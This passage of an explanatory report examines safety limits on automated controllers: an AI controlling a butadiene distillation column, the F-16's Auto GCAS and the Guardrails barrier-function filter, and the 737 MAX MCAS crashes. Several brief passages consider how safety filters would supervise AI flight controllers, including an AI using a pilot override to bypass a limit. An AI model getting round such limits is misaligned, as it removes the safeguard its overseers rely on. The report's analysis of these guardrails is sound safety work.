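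According to a footnote, the 40 per cent refers to the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, and the matching cut in carbon dioxide refers to the emissions from that steam. The figure does not mean that the whole plant, or necessarily the whole column, used 40 per cent less. Gopalakrishnan says the customer calculated and approved it. The announcement does not give the quantities of steam or explain how the companies allowed for differences in weather, production or available waste heat. The trials by Luo and colleagues in commercial buildings accounted for such differences much better, by alternating the AI with the old controller day by day.

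The companies have also given conflicting accounts of the maintenance shutdown. In the 2023 announcement, they said the same AI model could remain in use after the plant had been modified, and cited this as evidence of robustness. According to the later staff account, a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the team replaced it anyway. In that case, most of the year's results come from the new version and are little evidence of how well the old one would have coped with a changed plant.

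### Later deployments

Yokogawa has since sold FKDPP more widely, and in February 2023 it announced a service that offers FKDPP for edge controllers, small industrial computers installed near the equipment. *REFINING INDIA 2025* (PTQ, 2025) describes a newer procedure in which deep learning builds the simulator from two years of a plant's records. This saves engineers from modelling the plant by hand, but the records may contain few or no emergencies, so the simulator could be least accurate in those conditions.

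The largest announced deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents directly control the plant's acid gas removal unit. In this unit, a liquid called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then heats the amine to drive off those gases so the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, again after training in a simulator, and connected them to CENTUM VP to use the plant's safety functions.

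Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks remained intact, and that engineers used the simulator to test the agents against a wide range of disturbances and to check how they behaved near their boundaries. These would be the right tests, but the article gives no results. It also claims that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training, while Yokogawa says only that they can do so "to a certain extent".

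Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes a smaller, advisory-only trial at Craft Bank, a Japanese brewery, in which FKDPP produced a temperature schedule for fermenting beer. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule, set the temperatures by hand and checked the beer by taste and smell.

| Deployment | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
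| ENEOS Materials, butadiene column | 40% less steam and related CO2 | Steam used to hold the liquid level under manual control |
| Aramco, Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Not stated |
| Craft Bank, beer fermentation | 240 hours instead of 336 | The brewery's earlier method, at a constant temperature |

In October 2025, Yokogawa described the Fadhili figures as initial results from an installation still under detailed evaluation. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether the agents improved on manual control, well-tuned conventional control, or a period when the plant was running badly.

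In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard, which it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). In the 2022 test, the AI had communicated with CENTUM through an interface package. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the AI now runs inside the field control station, which also runs the ordinary loops, and operators watch it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. Le Fil IA publishes articles written by AI agents without prior human review, so this account needs confirmation. If it is right, the AI becomes easier to supervise, but keeping it separate from the software that limits it becomes more important.

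### Whether the limits held

The companies' accounts are decent evidence that the AI can control the column in routine operation. The plant shipped the product from the 35-day test after it met the required standards, and staff kept using the AI and asked to extend it to other processes. A plant would be unlikely to keep using or extend a controller that repeatedly produced substandard butadiene.

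An uneventful run does not by itself show that the limits held, because it has at least two possible explanations. The AI may have pushed against a limit that stopped it, or it may never have come near one. In the second case, the run shows that the AI behaved well but is almost no evidence about whether the guardrail works. Readers could tell which happened only if the companies published how often the control system reduced a valve command, how often an interlock acted, how often an operator took over, and how long the level spent outside its 5 per cent band. The companies' written statements include none of these figures.

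The counts matter more when a controller saves energy. Yokogawa and JSR explain that conventional APC is useful because steadier control lets a plant operate closer to its limits. If the AI saves steam or amine in the same way, a successful deployment may leave less room for error than the manual operation it replaced.

The length of the run also limits what we can conclude from it. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs at random, on average once every *m* days. The chance of seeing none in *T* days is e^(−T/m). For a fault that occurs every 12 days on average, the chance of seeing none in 35 days is e^(−35/12), or about 5 per cent. So 35 days without a fault are good evidence against faults that frequent, but not against faults that occur every few months. A year without a fault is similarly strong evidence against faults that occur about every four months or more often.

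Rare disturbances are harder still, because an AI that would handle them badly may have a perfect record simply because none has occurred. An event that happens once in ten years has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a given 35-day period and about a 10 per cent chance in a given year. The reported disturbances at Yokkaichi were rain, snow and seasonal temperature changes. These were a real test, since the conventional controllers could not handle them, but the plant's operators dealt with them routinely. The companies do not report a failed pump, a stuck level sensor or a sudden loss of steam while the AI was in control.

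No independent party published a measurement. JSR assessed the AI's safety and validity, while Yokogawa built the system and hoped to sell it to others. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the test, but funding it did not amount to auditing it. The Yokogawa manager who proposed the project and the JSR manager who took it up had served together on a committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines for evaluating AI reliability in plant safety. They probably knew what good evidence would look like, but they were judging their own project.

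Engineers can check whether the guardrails work without waiting years for the AI to make a mistake. They can test an interlock by feeding it a false reading. They can test a valve limit by replacing the AI's output with a deliberately bad command while the column is shut down.

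## Collision avoidance and safety filters on the F-16

Pilots have flown the F-16 fighter straight at a limit while engineers recorded what the guardrail did. Nobody has reported testing the butadiene column's guardrails with deliberately bad commands like these. The F-16 suits such tests because it is fly-by-wire, so a computer carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can change them on the way. One of its guardrails, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), entered service in 2014 and stops pilots from flying into the ground. Another, called Guardrails, flew on a research aircraft in September 2024. Both supervised a human pilot, not an AI.

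### How Auto GCAS predicts a crash

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or fixed their attention on a target. The Air Force calls this controlled flight into terrain. It accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA to prevent these crashes. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, reports an estimate that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft.

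The system combines satellite navigation with a digital terrain map and data on what the aircraft can do. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the system scans the terrain around the aircraft and along its projected path. When it predicts an imminent collision, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times his normal weight. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override the manoeuvre.

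A fixed minimum height would be a much simpler rule, and some invented figures show why it would not work. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and needs one second to roll its wings level. It descends 100 metres in that second and about another 135 metres during a steady 5 g pull, so the recovery has to begin at least 235 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive the same recovery takes about 650 metres. A minimum height of 650 metres would rule out low flying altogether, while one of 235 metres would be far too low for the steeper dive. (The real distances would be longer, since the figures leave out the time the aircraft takes to build up to 5 g.)

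The ground is a state limit, and the aircraft is in the safe set as long as the pull-up can still clear it. Auto GCAS is therefore a switching design, like Simplex, with a pilot as the main controller and a very simple manoeuvre as the fallback.

### Late intervention and nuisance activations

Fighter pilots dive toward the ground when they attack ground targets, and the dive can look exactly like a crash until the pilot pulls out. If a guardrail interrupted these attacks, pilots would soon look for ways to switch it off. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory both say the system waits until the last instant to intervene, and this is the main protection they describe against nuisance activations.

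In the hypothetical 30-degree dive, a system that acted two seconds sooner would take over at 435 metres instead of 235, interrupting every pilot who planned to pull out at 400 metres. But waiting leaves almost no margin for error, so a mistake in the map, the measured height or the estimate of how hard the aircraft can pull matters much more.

The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014. Within four months the system had made its first save, pulling a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. It did not intervene until it was nearly too late for anyone to recover.

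The override also reduces the harm from a nuisance activation, because a pilot who can see that the system is wrong can refuse the manoeuvre. This makes sense when the main controller is a person who can see outside the aircraft. If an AI were flying, its designers would have to prevent it from using the override, or the limit would again depend on the AI's judgement.

Before the Air Force adopted the system, a test team flew 141 hours and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A system that failed one recovery in 500 would have only about a 4 per cent chance of completing 1,600 without a failure. But deliberately triggered recoveries reveal little about nuisance activations, which happen on ordinary missions when no recovery is needed. Lockheed Martin gives no rate for nuisance activations.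 The Air Force seems satisfied, since Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade the F-16 system is under way.

### Aircraft saved and aircraft lost

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, a figure that may be more recent. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli business gave the same figures, as a minimum, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Both counts have one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the aircraft was a two-seater.

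Totals of saves are somewhat uncertain because counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy for the student pilot in one of Lockheed Martin's examples, who blacked out in a high-speed manoeuvre and came round while the aircraft was already recovering. It is much harder when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up half a second later. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three activations on another fighter, the F-22, between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, considered one of them a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three.

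The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but does not explain the figure. A list of saves could not establish it without a count of the crashes that happened with the system fitted and working.

An F-16 that crashed after taking off from Osan, South Korea, in May 2023 was fitted with Auto GCAS, but the system was not working. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) summarises the official investigation. The aircraft took off in rain and thick cloud and partly lost electrical power 11 seconds later. In less than half a minute it lost its inertial navigation, Auto GCAS and much of its head-up display, and the failed systems showed no warning messages. The pilot's main and backup horizon displays disagreed, so he could not tell which way was up. He ejected safely 710 feet above the ground, less than three minutes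 after take-off.

Auto GCAS is meant for this kind of disorientation, but the fault that disoriented the pilot also disabled the guardrail and prevented him from starting an automatic recovery himself. Investigators never found the cause of the power failure. The case suggests that a guardrail's power supply should be as separate as the sensors and logic of a safety instrumented system.

The system also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, which Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system to do. It presumably cannot avoid an obstacle missing from its map, such as a new mast. The Air Force first installed it on the F-16 models known as Block 40 and 50, more than 600 aircraft, and added it to the older Block 30 later.

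### Control barrier functions

An abrupt 5 g pull is acceptable to avoid a crash, but it would be a poor way to enforce a limit that pilots approach every day, such as the edge of a training area. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter, based on control barrier functions, that gradually shifts control from the pilot to a backup manoeuvre and gives it back when the pilot turns away from the limit.

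A control barrier function turns a limit into a number, h, that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. In the textbook version, a filter then restricts how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Suppose h is the height above a floor in feet and α is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, but at only 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. Because the permitted speed shrinks with height, the aircraft settles towards the floor and never crosses it.

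This works only if the aircraft can follow the rule. With α at 0.5, the rule permits a descent of 500 feet per second at a height of 1,000 feet. To keep following it from there, the aircraft would have to slow its descent by 250 feet per second every second, which takes nearly 8 g on top of the 1 g that holds it up. If the operators limit the aircraft to 4 g, no permitted command satisfies the rule, and the aircraft may go through the floor even though it followed the rule until then. The barrier function therefore has to account for what the aircraft can do within its limits. Engineers can calculate such a function exactly for simple systems, but the calculation becomes impractical as the number of variables rises.

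Guardrails avoids this problem by simulating one manoeuvre already known to be safe. It also avoids a drawback of the usual filters, which solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the pilot's. When the safe region comes from a simulation, that optimisation requires working out how the whole simulated path would change with each variable, which is slow for an aircraft model.

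### The backup turn and the safe set

In Guardrails, the constraint function h describes only the aircraft's present state, and it is zero or positive when the aircraft satisfies the limit. For an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, h is the altitude minus 18,700, and for a ceiling it is the ceiling minus the altitude. For a boundary on the map, Singletary and colleagues converted the distance into the time left before the aircraft would reach it. When several limits apply, h is the smallest of their separate values, which must share a common scale because feet and seconds can't be compared directly.

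The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, to whichever side makes the turn shorter. It takes the aircraft away from the boundary and, because the turn is level, away from neither the floor nor the ceiling but towards neither of them either. The radius of such a turn is

V² / (g × tan φ)

where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration of gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary 2 kilometres away has not crossed it yet, but this turn can no longer prevent the crossing. With 75 degrees of bank the radius is only about 1.1 kilometres, and the turn takes nearly 4 g.

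So the filter simulates the turn from the aircraft's current state over a fixed period and finds the smallest value of h during it. It also checks that the path ends in a backup set, a region in which the manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within its limits from then on. The safety margin is the worse of the two results, and the safe set is all states with a margin of zero or more.

An aircraft that starts in this set of states can stay in it by flying the turn, because each later point on a safe path is also the start of a safe path. The pilot can do anything else as long as the turn remains available.

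The backup set is the least convincing part of this construction. The paper's example defines it as the set of headings past the end of the turn. Flying away from one straight boundary is safe indefinitely, but inside a closed area the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side. A heading also doesn't determine altitude or position, yet the theorem requires every state in the backup set to satisfy the limits. A fallback that circles inside the permitted area would better support a lasting guarantee.

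Singletary and colleagues had an easier problem in their earlier work with quadrotors, small drones with four propellers. The backup manoeuvre was to brake to a standstill, and one drone flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour stopped before reaching an invisible wall. A jet has to turn instead because it must keep moving.

### Blending the two commands

The filter combines the pilot's command with the command that the backup manoeuvre would give at that moment:

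u = (1 − λ) × pilot command + λ × backup command

λ = exp(−β × max(0, margin))

Here u is the command sent to the aircraft, and β sets how sharply the filter takes over. When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. As the margin falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes full control.

In an example with invented values, β = 1 and the aircraft is flying level just above its floor. The pilot pushes the stick forward to command 0.2 g, which would make the aircraft descend. The backup manoeuvre commands 1.0 g, enough to stay level.

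| Safety margin | λ | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.24 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 g |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 g |

At a margin of 1 the aircraft still accelerates downwards, but less than the pilot wants. A switching filter would have passed the pilot's 0.2 g command unchanged until the margin reached zero, then jumped to 1.0 g. With β = 3, the blend would behave more like a switch, because the command would still be 0.24 g at a margin of 1 and most of the change would come closer to the limit.

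In the safety proof, the aircraft can leave the safe set only by passing through a margin of zero. At zero margin, the command comes entirely from the backup manoeuvre, which keeps the aircraft inside the set, and the pilot's command has no influence. The proof also needs the command to change smoothly with the aircraft's state, which is why the formula has no sudden step.

### Why a clamp is enough for g but not for altitude

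The team also limited the load factor, the g-force the pilot feels, to between 0.2 and 4 g, using an ordinary clamp without prediction.

Their model treats the load factor as following the command with a short lag:

rate of change of load factor = (command − load factor) / τ

where τ is the length of the lag. The load factor always moves towards the command and never past it. If it starts between 0.2 and 4 g, and every command lies between 0.2 and 4 g, it has to stay in that range. An action limit on the command therefore enforces the state limit as well, provided that the model is right.

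The stick controls altitude less directly than load factor. Load factor changes the aircraft's pitch, pitch determines how fast it climbs or descends, and altitude changes only as the climb or descent continues. No fixed range of commands can therefore keep an aircraft above an altitude floor while still letting it manoeuvre. A command of 0.9 g is ordinary, but an aircraft that holds it from level flight will eventually descend through any floor. By then, it may be descending too fast for a command that would have saved it earlier to work. The hypothetical computer room overheated for the same reason, even though every setpoint was within its permitted range.

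### The flights of September 2024

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified so that experimental software can fly it. In five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, they completed 14 test points, each a planned trial of one limit or a combination of limits, and report success on all of them. They believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

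In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ never quite reached 1, so the pilot kept some control throughout, and λ dropped quickly when he turned away from a limit. When he kept pushing near a limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down because control was shifting rapidly between him and the backup manoeuvre.

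In the boundary test, the pilot flew straight at an invisible line. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ greatly from his, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the line. He then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll toward the forbidden side. λ stayed close to 1, and the filter reduced his roll commands to almost nothing, which kept the aircraft on its side of the line.

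Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot dived at about five degrees to reach the floor and the boundary together, and the filter banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees while pulling the nose up. The test ended when he took over from the filter. In another, the aircraft reached the floor during a second run at the boundary, and the pilot pulled up hard himself. The filter limited his command to 4 g. This is good evidence for the g-limit but weaker evidence for the floor, because the pilot was no longer trying to fly below it. In a more demanding 10-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits, and the aircraft stayed above the floor and on the right side of the boundary each time.

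The commands stayed within the range, but the measured load factor briefly exceeded the g-limit by fractions of a g. The paper says elsewhere that Guardrails satisfied the prescribed constraints in all the tests, which is true of the altitude and boundary results but not strictly true of the load factor. An overshoot of that size is unlikely to hurt a pilot when the limit is 4 g, but it would matter if the limit were set at the point where something breaks.

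These results are stronger than the uneventful 35 days on the distillation column, because the pilot pushed against the limits and the recordings show the filter changing his commands. But there were only 14 test points, and a filter that failed one test in six would still have about an 8 per cent chance of passing all 14. Some tests contained several attempts, so the evidence is somewhat stronger than that figure suggests. The floor was sensibly set thousands of feet above the desert for the test, so nobody has yet relied on this filter to avoid real ground.

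### Where the proof and the aircraft differ

The theorem applies to the mathematical model inside the filter, which is much simpler than an F-16. The model treats the aircraft as a point that always flies where its nose is pointing. It uses a simple lag for both the roll rate and the load factor. It leaves out wind, and it has no equation for airspeed because the filter does not control speed.

The overshoots of the g-limit come from one of these simplifications, the assumption that the load factor follows the command with a simple lag. Under that assumption, overshooting would be impossible. The real control surfaces and actuators behave in a more complicated way, so the load factor went past the command before it settled. Singletary and colleagues suggest clamping the command at a slightly lower value, or using a better model and treating the load factor as a state limit.

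Wind could cause a larger error at a boundary. In the turn with a radius of 2.4 kilometres, the aircraft takes about 18 seconds to go from flying straight at the boundary to flying parallel with it. A wind of 20 metres per second towards the boundary would carry it about 370 metres further than the model predicts. The filter keeps recalculating the margin from the measured position, so it would respond to some of the drift. But once the margin reaches zero, only the backup turn remains, and the wind would push the aircraft over the boundary during that turn. A buffer of a few hundred metres would prevent this in the example, but would reduce the usable airspace.

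The missing airspeed equation also had effects in flight. The paper reports rapid losses of speed in some tests and suggests limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. A slower aircraft cannot pull as many g, so losing speed can eventually make the backup manoeuvre impossible. A filter can enforce all its limits while something they don't cover gets worse, and none of the limits in these tests covered speed.

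The theorem also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer updates its commands in steps. An aircraft with a tiny positive margin at one step could have a negative margin at the next. With fast updates this error is probably small compared with the effect of wind, but it is another reason to keep a buffer.

Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their assurances depend on the model. They defend it by citing other research in which filters with very simple models kept drones and legged robots safe, and theory that extends such results to more complicated systems. This makes their approach reasonable, but the theory requires a bound on how far the real aircraft departs from the model. They do not calculate one for the F-16, so what is known about the real aircraft comes from the flights.

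They also list shortcomings in the filter's behaviour. It began to intervene relatively far from the floor, which restricted the pilot more than safety required. Having it take over more firmly near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but they decided against this because it would leave the pilot with less control there. They would also like a more gradual roll into the boundary turn and a manoeuvre for avoiding other aircraft.

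Singletary is the co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety products for robots from this line of research. The other three named authors work at universities, and the US Air Force's research office funded the project. The paper does not disclose the exact backup controller, but gives one that "could achieve a similar result". The team tuned the real controller in simulation and with pilots' comments on how it felt. Outside engineers can check the theorem but cannot repeat the flight tests or simulations with the same controller. The Test Pilot School's part in the flights is some reassurance, though the developers wrote the published analysis.

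### A human pilot in place of an AI

According to its introduction, the paper demonstrates Guardrails supervising both human pilots and AI-based flight controllers. But all the F-16 flights it reports, and the earlier drone tests it describes, had a human pilot.

The theorem applies to any source of commands, provided the commands do not jump suddenly as the aircraft's state changes. Many neural networks meet this condition, although some change their output so steeply that meeting it means little in practice. An AI that picks from a list of separate manoeuvres could break the condition by switching from one to another at a threshold.

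Test pilots were in some respects a harder test than an AI would be, because they knew where the limits were and tried to break them, while a well-trained AI might seldom go near them. But an AI can reverse its commands many times a second, faster than a hand can move a stick, and it can stay at the edge of a limit for hours without getting tired. The gentle bouncing near the floor came from a person pushing steadily. Nobody has shown how the same blend would behave with a fast controller, particularly one that learned to fly with the filter in place and came to depend on it.

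It still makes sense to test a filter with a human pilot before using it with an AI controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in spacecraft, where engineers do not trust AI controllers enough to run the tests needed to build that trust. A filter with a track record on piloted flights could help close that gap for aircraft.

The VISTA could be used for the missing test. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, on 12 flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). An earlier upgrade had made those flights possible by adding a system for autonomous control, through which Guardrails also connects to the aircraft. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes a further upgrade that will add a radar and more computing capacity. An AI instructed to cross the boundary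 could then take the place of the test pilot, while a person in the cockpit could still switch off both the AI and Guardrails.

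## The 737 MAX and a limit that repetition could exceed

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing had limited the size of each push but not the number of pushes. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed all 346 people on board. MCAS was a fixed rule, not a learned model, but an AI with a limit on each action could fail in the same way.

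### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to pitch up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the control column. The column moves a different surface, the elevator, which is hinged to the back of the stabiliser.

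*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), describes when MCAS moved the stabiliser. It did so when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the measured angle stayed above the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

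### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, presumably because slower air pushes less on the tail.

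Hours after the programme's leaders approved this redesign, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew about it.

Boeing had already built a version with more safeguards for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version took readings from at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the column.

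### How the pilot became the safeguard

Manufacturers rate each possible failure by how serious its effects would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating did not require MCAS to use a second sensor. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight and switched to the other on the next.

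The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it with the column, and promptly trim away the remaining force. Boeing expected them to respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance.

Boeing tested the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but the NTSB found that the tests had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A false high reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produces warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in Boeing's tests therefore had a much easier problem to diagnose than the accident crews. Boeing repeated the assessment after the March 2016 redesign and kept the same rating.

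Boeing had an earlier warning from a simulator trial in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The trial involved a demanding turn outside normal airline flying, so it did not directly test the conditions of the later accidents. Boeing still recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

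The four-second figure had little evidence to support it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel that examined the certification, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on response times. JATR (2019) recommended that the FAA reconsider whether these standards suit modern aircraft, where one fault can set off several alarms.

### Why the total had no limit

The 2.5-degree limit applied to one activation. The stabiliser's total displacement was

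total = sum of (MCAS movement − pilot's correction)

over all the activations. If the pilot fully reverses each movement, the total never exceeds 2.5 degrees. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) quotes the JATR panel's finding that Boeing relied on this. Boeing considered several activations no worse than one because it assumed the crew would trim the aircraft properly after each of them.

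If a pilot reverses only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the error grows by half a degree each time and reaches 5 degrees after ten activations. Two activations with no correction produce the same error, and Indonesian investigators using a simulator found the column "too heavy" to move after two such activations.

The reset rule made this worse. The FAA explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a trim input of any length reset MCAS once the pilot released the switch. MCAS could then move the stabiliser by another full, fixed amount from its current position, even if the pilot's brief tap had corrected almost nothing. Boeing had counted on pilots' corrections to keep repeated activations harmless, but those corrections also allowed MCAS to activate again.

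Boeing's engineers came close to finding the problem in June 2016, when a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to trim. One engineer wrote that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider it a safety issue. Another believed that MCAS would shut down if its sensor was faulty, but it did not in either accident. Boeing decided against a redesign at a review meeting that month. The programme's chief engineer later told the House committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

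### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, according to the *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight, to Jakarta. After countering it several times, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. He turned the motor back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. They reported several faults, but did not mention the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches.

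A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning as flight 610. The left stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and warnings of disagreement between the left and right airspeeds and altitudes soon followed. The NTSB describes what happened once the crew had retracted the flaps:

- MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. About five seconds after they finished, MCAS acted again.
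- The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so this stopped it.
- They retracted the flaps again, and MCAS acted more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered every activation, but only partly countered the last few.

The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew had started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds but had not identified a runaway stabiliser, whose checklist calls for the cutout switches. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, giving them an average of less than 18 seconds between the start of one activation and the next. It could overcome them while keeping each movement within its 2.5-degree limit.

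### What differed on Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered pilots facing these symptoms to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. When Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its crew had instructions that the Lion Air crew had lacked.

Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right sensor's. According to the NTSB, which drew on the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, once the flaps had retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. He fully reversed the second activation but not the rest of the first. After these two activations, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

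The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots, which suggests the motor was connected again. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the nose dropped. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

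The House committee counts four activations on this flight, while the NTSB describes three movements of the stabiliser. One command may have come while the motor was disconnected, which could explain the difference. On either count, it took far fewer activations to bring down this flight than Lion Air 610, because the crew never recovered from the first one.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. In November 2020, it published its case for returning the plane to service and listed a change for each defect.

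| Defect | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor reading could activate MCAS | MCAS uses both sensors, with safeguards against a false reading from either |
| Each correction by the pilot allowed another activation | MCAS acts once per high-angle event, and again only after the angle has returned to a low value |
| MCAS moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from any position | MCAS stops where the elevator can still give the pilot enough control |
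| Crews could not manage the failure and its many warnings | Eight new or revised emergency procedures, and more training |
| The warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator | The warning works on every MAX |
| A rare computer fault could also drive the stabiliser and required a quick response | A monitor detects and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands |
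| A repair shop returned a miscalibrated sensor to service | An independent check follows each repair, and airlines had to test both sensors before the aircraft flew again |

MCAS now stays off when its two sensors disagree, because comparing their readings doesn't show which one is wrong. Pilots then lose its help near a stall, but a wrong reading from one sensor no longer makes MCAS push the nose down. Two sensors that fail in the same way could still give the same false reading. Boeing says that MCAS would then activate only once, and that pilots could override it with the control column.

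The third change replaces an action limit with a state limit, which depends on the position the stabiliser has reached. It should therefore hold even if a faulty signal keeps switching between high and low and creates several separate events.

The FAA ran about 50 hours of its own flight or simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's testing. Because the FAA had certified the original design, the European regulator's separate assessment is valuable additional evidence. EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes that assessment as entirely independent.

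### The dispute over crews, maintenance and training

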